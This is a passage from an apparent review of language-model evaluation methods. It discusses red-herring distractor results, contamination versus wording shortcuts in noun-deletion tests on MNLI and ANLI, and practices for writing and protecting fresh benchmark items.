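| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 31% |

The differences between the drops in points could easily be due to chance. But the last group has only five models, so the data are also consistent with reasoning reducing the drop by several points. Models that reason by default did lose a smaller share of their right answers.

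Grading errors are unlikely to explain the drop. Grok 4.3 graded most answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample. Their grades matched on 97.6% of the sample and showed almost the same drop, 15.0 and 15.2 points. On 7,434 short answers that a fixed rule could mark, the drop was 21.0 points.

When the prompt asked for an explanation, the red herring cut the share of replies with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share in which the answer followed from the reasoning fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%, so a reader who checked only for that would have missed most of the new errors.

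In a separate exercise, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with red herrings 0.18 points easier on average, although they got more of them wrong. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is weak. The ratings also give little support to the paper's title, because a model can rate a problem as easy without being confident in its answer.

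The red herring lowered scores by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems that models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter they rated hardest. The drop was smaller on the hardest problems partly because scores there had less room to fall. Across ten clean attempts, the model never answered correctly in 42% of model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter, compared with 14% in the easiest.

### Whether contamination or a faulty test could explain it

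Akimitsu gives two reasons why contamination can't explain the drop. One is that the same model answers both versions of each problem, so whatever it remembers should cancel out. It doesn't always cancel out, because Model B also remembers the published problems, but its memory helps only on the clean versions, which makes the drop larger.

The better reason is that the problems in their current form appear in no public source. The appendix mentions underlying questions from doctoral qualifying exams, and models may have seen those. But recall could cause the whole drop only if it added about 12 points to the clean scores, still worked after the exam questions were changed, and then failed when a short passage was added. This would have to happen in dozens of models from many developers, which is hard to believe.

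GERB is therefore good evidence that a large drop can occur with little or no contamination. It has no published problems for comparison, though, so it can't show whether contamination would make the drop larger.

A fault in the test is harder to rule out because most readers can't check whether the red herrings leave the answers unchanged. Akimitsu withholds the problems to keep them out of training data and shares them only with researchers who agree not to republish them. Checking matters in economics because a sentence about a tax or a fixed cost can change which solution is best. The paper says the answers stay the same, but it describes no independent audit of the passages and gives no human scores.

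The models' explanations don't settle the question, because a model that sensibly interpreted an ambiguous passage would also give a coherent argument for a different answer. GERB also has no filler condition.

### Memory or cues in the wording

Some models' scores fall surprisingly little when testers delete words that a person would need. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) examines whether this is because the models remember the items or because the remaining words give away the answers. It reports results for eight language models on pairs of sentences, where the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

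They compared two published benchmarks. In MNLI, the second sentence often contains a cue, such as "not" or "never" in a contradiction. The people who wrote ANLI were trying to fool strong models, so its sentences contain fewer cues. The main test deletes every noun and measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

share kept = (altered score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

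Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 88.9% on clean MNLI items and about 68.5% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 63% of its lead over chance. All the models that answered directly kept a much larger share of their lead on MNLI (36% to 70%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%).

MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorization seems a plausible explanation for why scores on it held up. For the OLMo models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search public training data from the previous version of OLMo. They found the first sentence of 21% of MNLI items there, compared with 72% of items in the first round of ANLI, where scores held up far less well. Scores on items whose text appeared in the data did not hold up better than scores on the rest. But the search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed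 items that the models had seen in another form.

For a stronger test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other models write a second sentence for each. The models wrote some of these in MNLI's style and others under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose labels matched. The table shows what percentage of its advantage each model kept when the nouns were deleted.

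| Model | Published MNLI | New, MNLI style | New, without the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 75 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 50 | 42 |

All eight models kept more of their scores on new items in the same style than on the published items, whereas they would have kept the most on the published items if memory were protecting the scores. They kept less on new items without the cues. Deleting everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", reversed this difference between the two sets of new items. The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the items without the cues.

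The new items probably exaggerate the effect of the cues. A simple program given only the second sentence got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. The items without cues also had longer second sentences, and most items had a label from only one volunteer. Still, memorization can't easily explain the reversal, because the models could not have seen any of these items.

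### What carries over to insertions

Deleting a question's nouns may remove information needed to answer it, so a high score afterwards suggests that the model is using a shortcut. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the pears, leaves that information in place, so a model with a sound method should still score well, while relying on a shortcut can lower the score.

Using new items to separate memory from shortcuts does carry over to distractor tests. If a model adds the pears on a problem it has never seen, it can't be recalling that problem. The tester can then remove the suspected cue by changing "7 pears" to "some pears". If the drop in score disappears, the model was probably using every number in the text, much as the models here relied on words such as "not".

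Altered text can also push a model towards one answer regardless of the question. When nouns were removed from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, up from 52%. It kept only 22% of its advantage in raw accuracy, but 49% after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this preference by subtracting each answer's average score. A distractor in a multiple-choice test could have a similar effect, so testers should check whether the model chooses one option much more often when the distractor is added.

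A model can also answer correctly despite altered text because it already knows the answer. On yes-or-no biomedical questions, five models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage when given no supporting evidence. Such a model might ignore a misleading document without evaluating it, so testers who add documents should also ask each question without them.

### Writing new items

A new exam question may still resemble an old one. *MathArena* (2025) searched the web for problems like those in AIME 2025 and found possible matches for at least six of them in posts on a maths forum. Testers should run the same kind of search for each new problem before using it.

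A model may still have seen problems published after its stated knowledge cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) tested a Gemini model with a cutoff of January 2025 on a physics exam from July 2025. But the model came out in February 2026, and developers often add newer material in the later stages of training. It is therefore safer to use problems published after a model's release. *How Much Is Left Matters* used AIME 2026 partly because it was newer than all seven of the paper's models, whereas AIME 2025 was newer than only some.

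Inventing the subject matter gives better protection but takes more work. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes CL-Bench, for which experts write material such as the laws of a fictional country, spending about 20 hours on each context. GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks without that material. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) takes less work, using a program to turn each six months of new research papers into questions about missing or reordered text. These questions are easy to renew but test a narrower range of skills.

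Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had models draft items and people check them. They spent $126 on hosted models, including for the tests. The volunteers' labels matched the intended answers on 85.6% of the generated items they labelled, so about one in seven was unusable. The researchers did not test the two models that wrote the items, which was sensible because a model's own wording may be easier for it.

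### Keeping them new

A private test set prevents only one of the five kinds of exposure that Angulo and colleagues list, which is training on the items themselves. A model may still have been trained on the source material, on reports of how an event turned out, or on other questions built from the same template. An agent with web access may also find the answer during the test.

Many testers keep the live items private and publish a few examples, as *M-GATE* (2026) does for its translation benchmark. Testers who share their items can encrypt the files or add a canary string, a distinctive marker that helps developers filter the items out of training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes both methods. A canary string works only if developers look for it and nobody copies the items without it.

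Running the test can expose the questions too. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) cites work that lists calls to closed models, along with web crawls, as a source of contamination. The company that runs the model receives each question in plain text, and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that even a promise not to keep records may not prevent a leak. It proposes running the model on encrypted hardware that hides the weights from the tester and the questions from the company. GERB had no such protection, so the next generation of models may have seen its problems already.

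Test items are hard to audit while they are private, but once published they soon stop being new to models. To address this, a tester can write all the items at once and divide them randomly into several batches. The tester uses one batch for each round of testing, then publishes it with the models' answers so that others can check the added distractors and hints. The remaining batches stay private for later models. Bean and colleagues likewise recommend holding some items back for continued testing.

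Once items are public, they can spread within weeks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) says that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, and warns that even restricted benchmarks can leak indirectly. The study of maths proofs recommends using problems from competitions held in the last three to six months. After running the items once on a hosted model, a cautious tester would assume that the company's later models have seen them.

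Publishing the test items doesn't affect a model whose weights are already fixed if it can't search the web. Testers can therefore save an open model released before the items were published and keep using it as a reference. Hosted models are less reliable for this because a company can change the model without changing its name.
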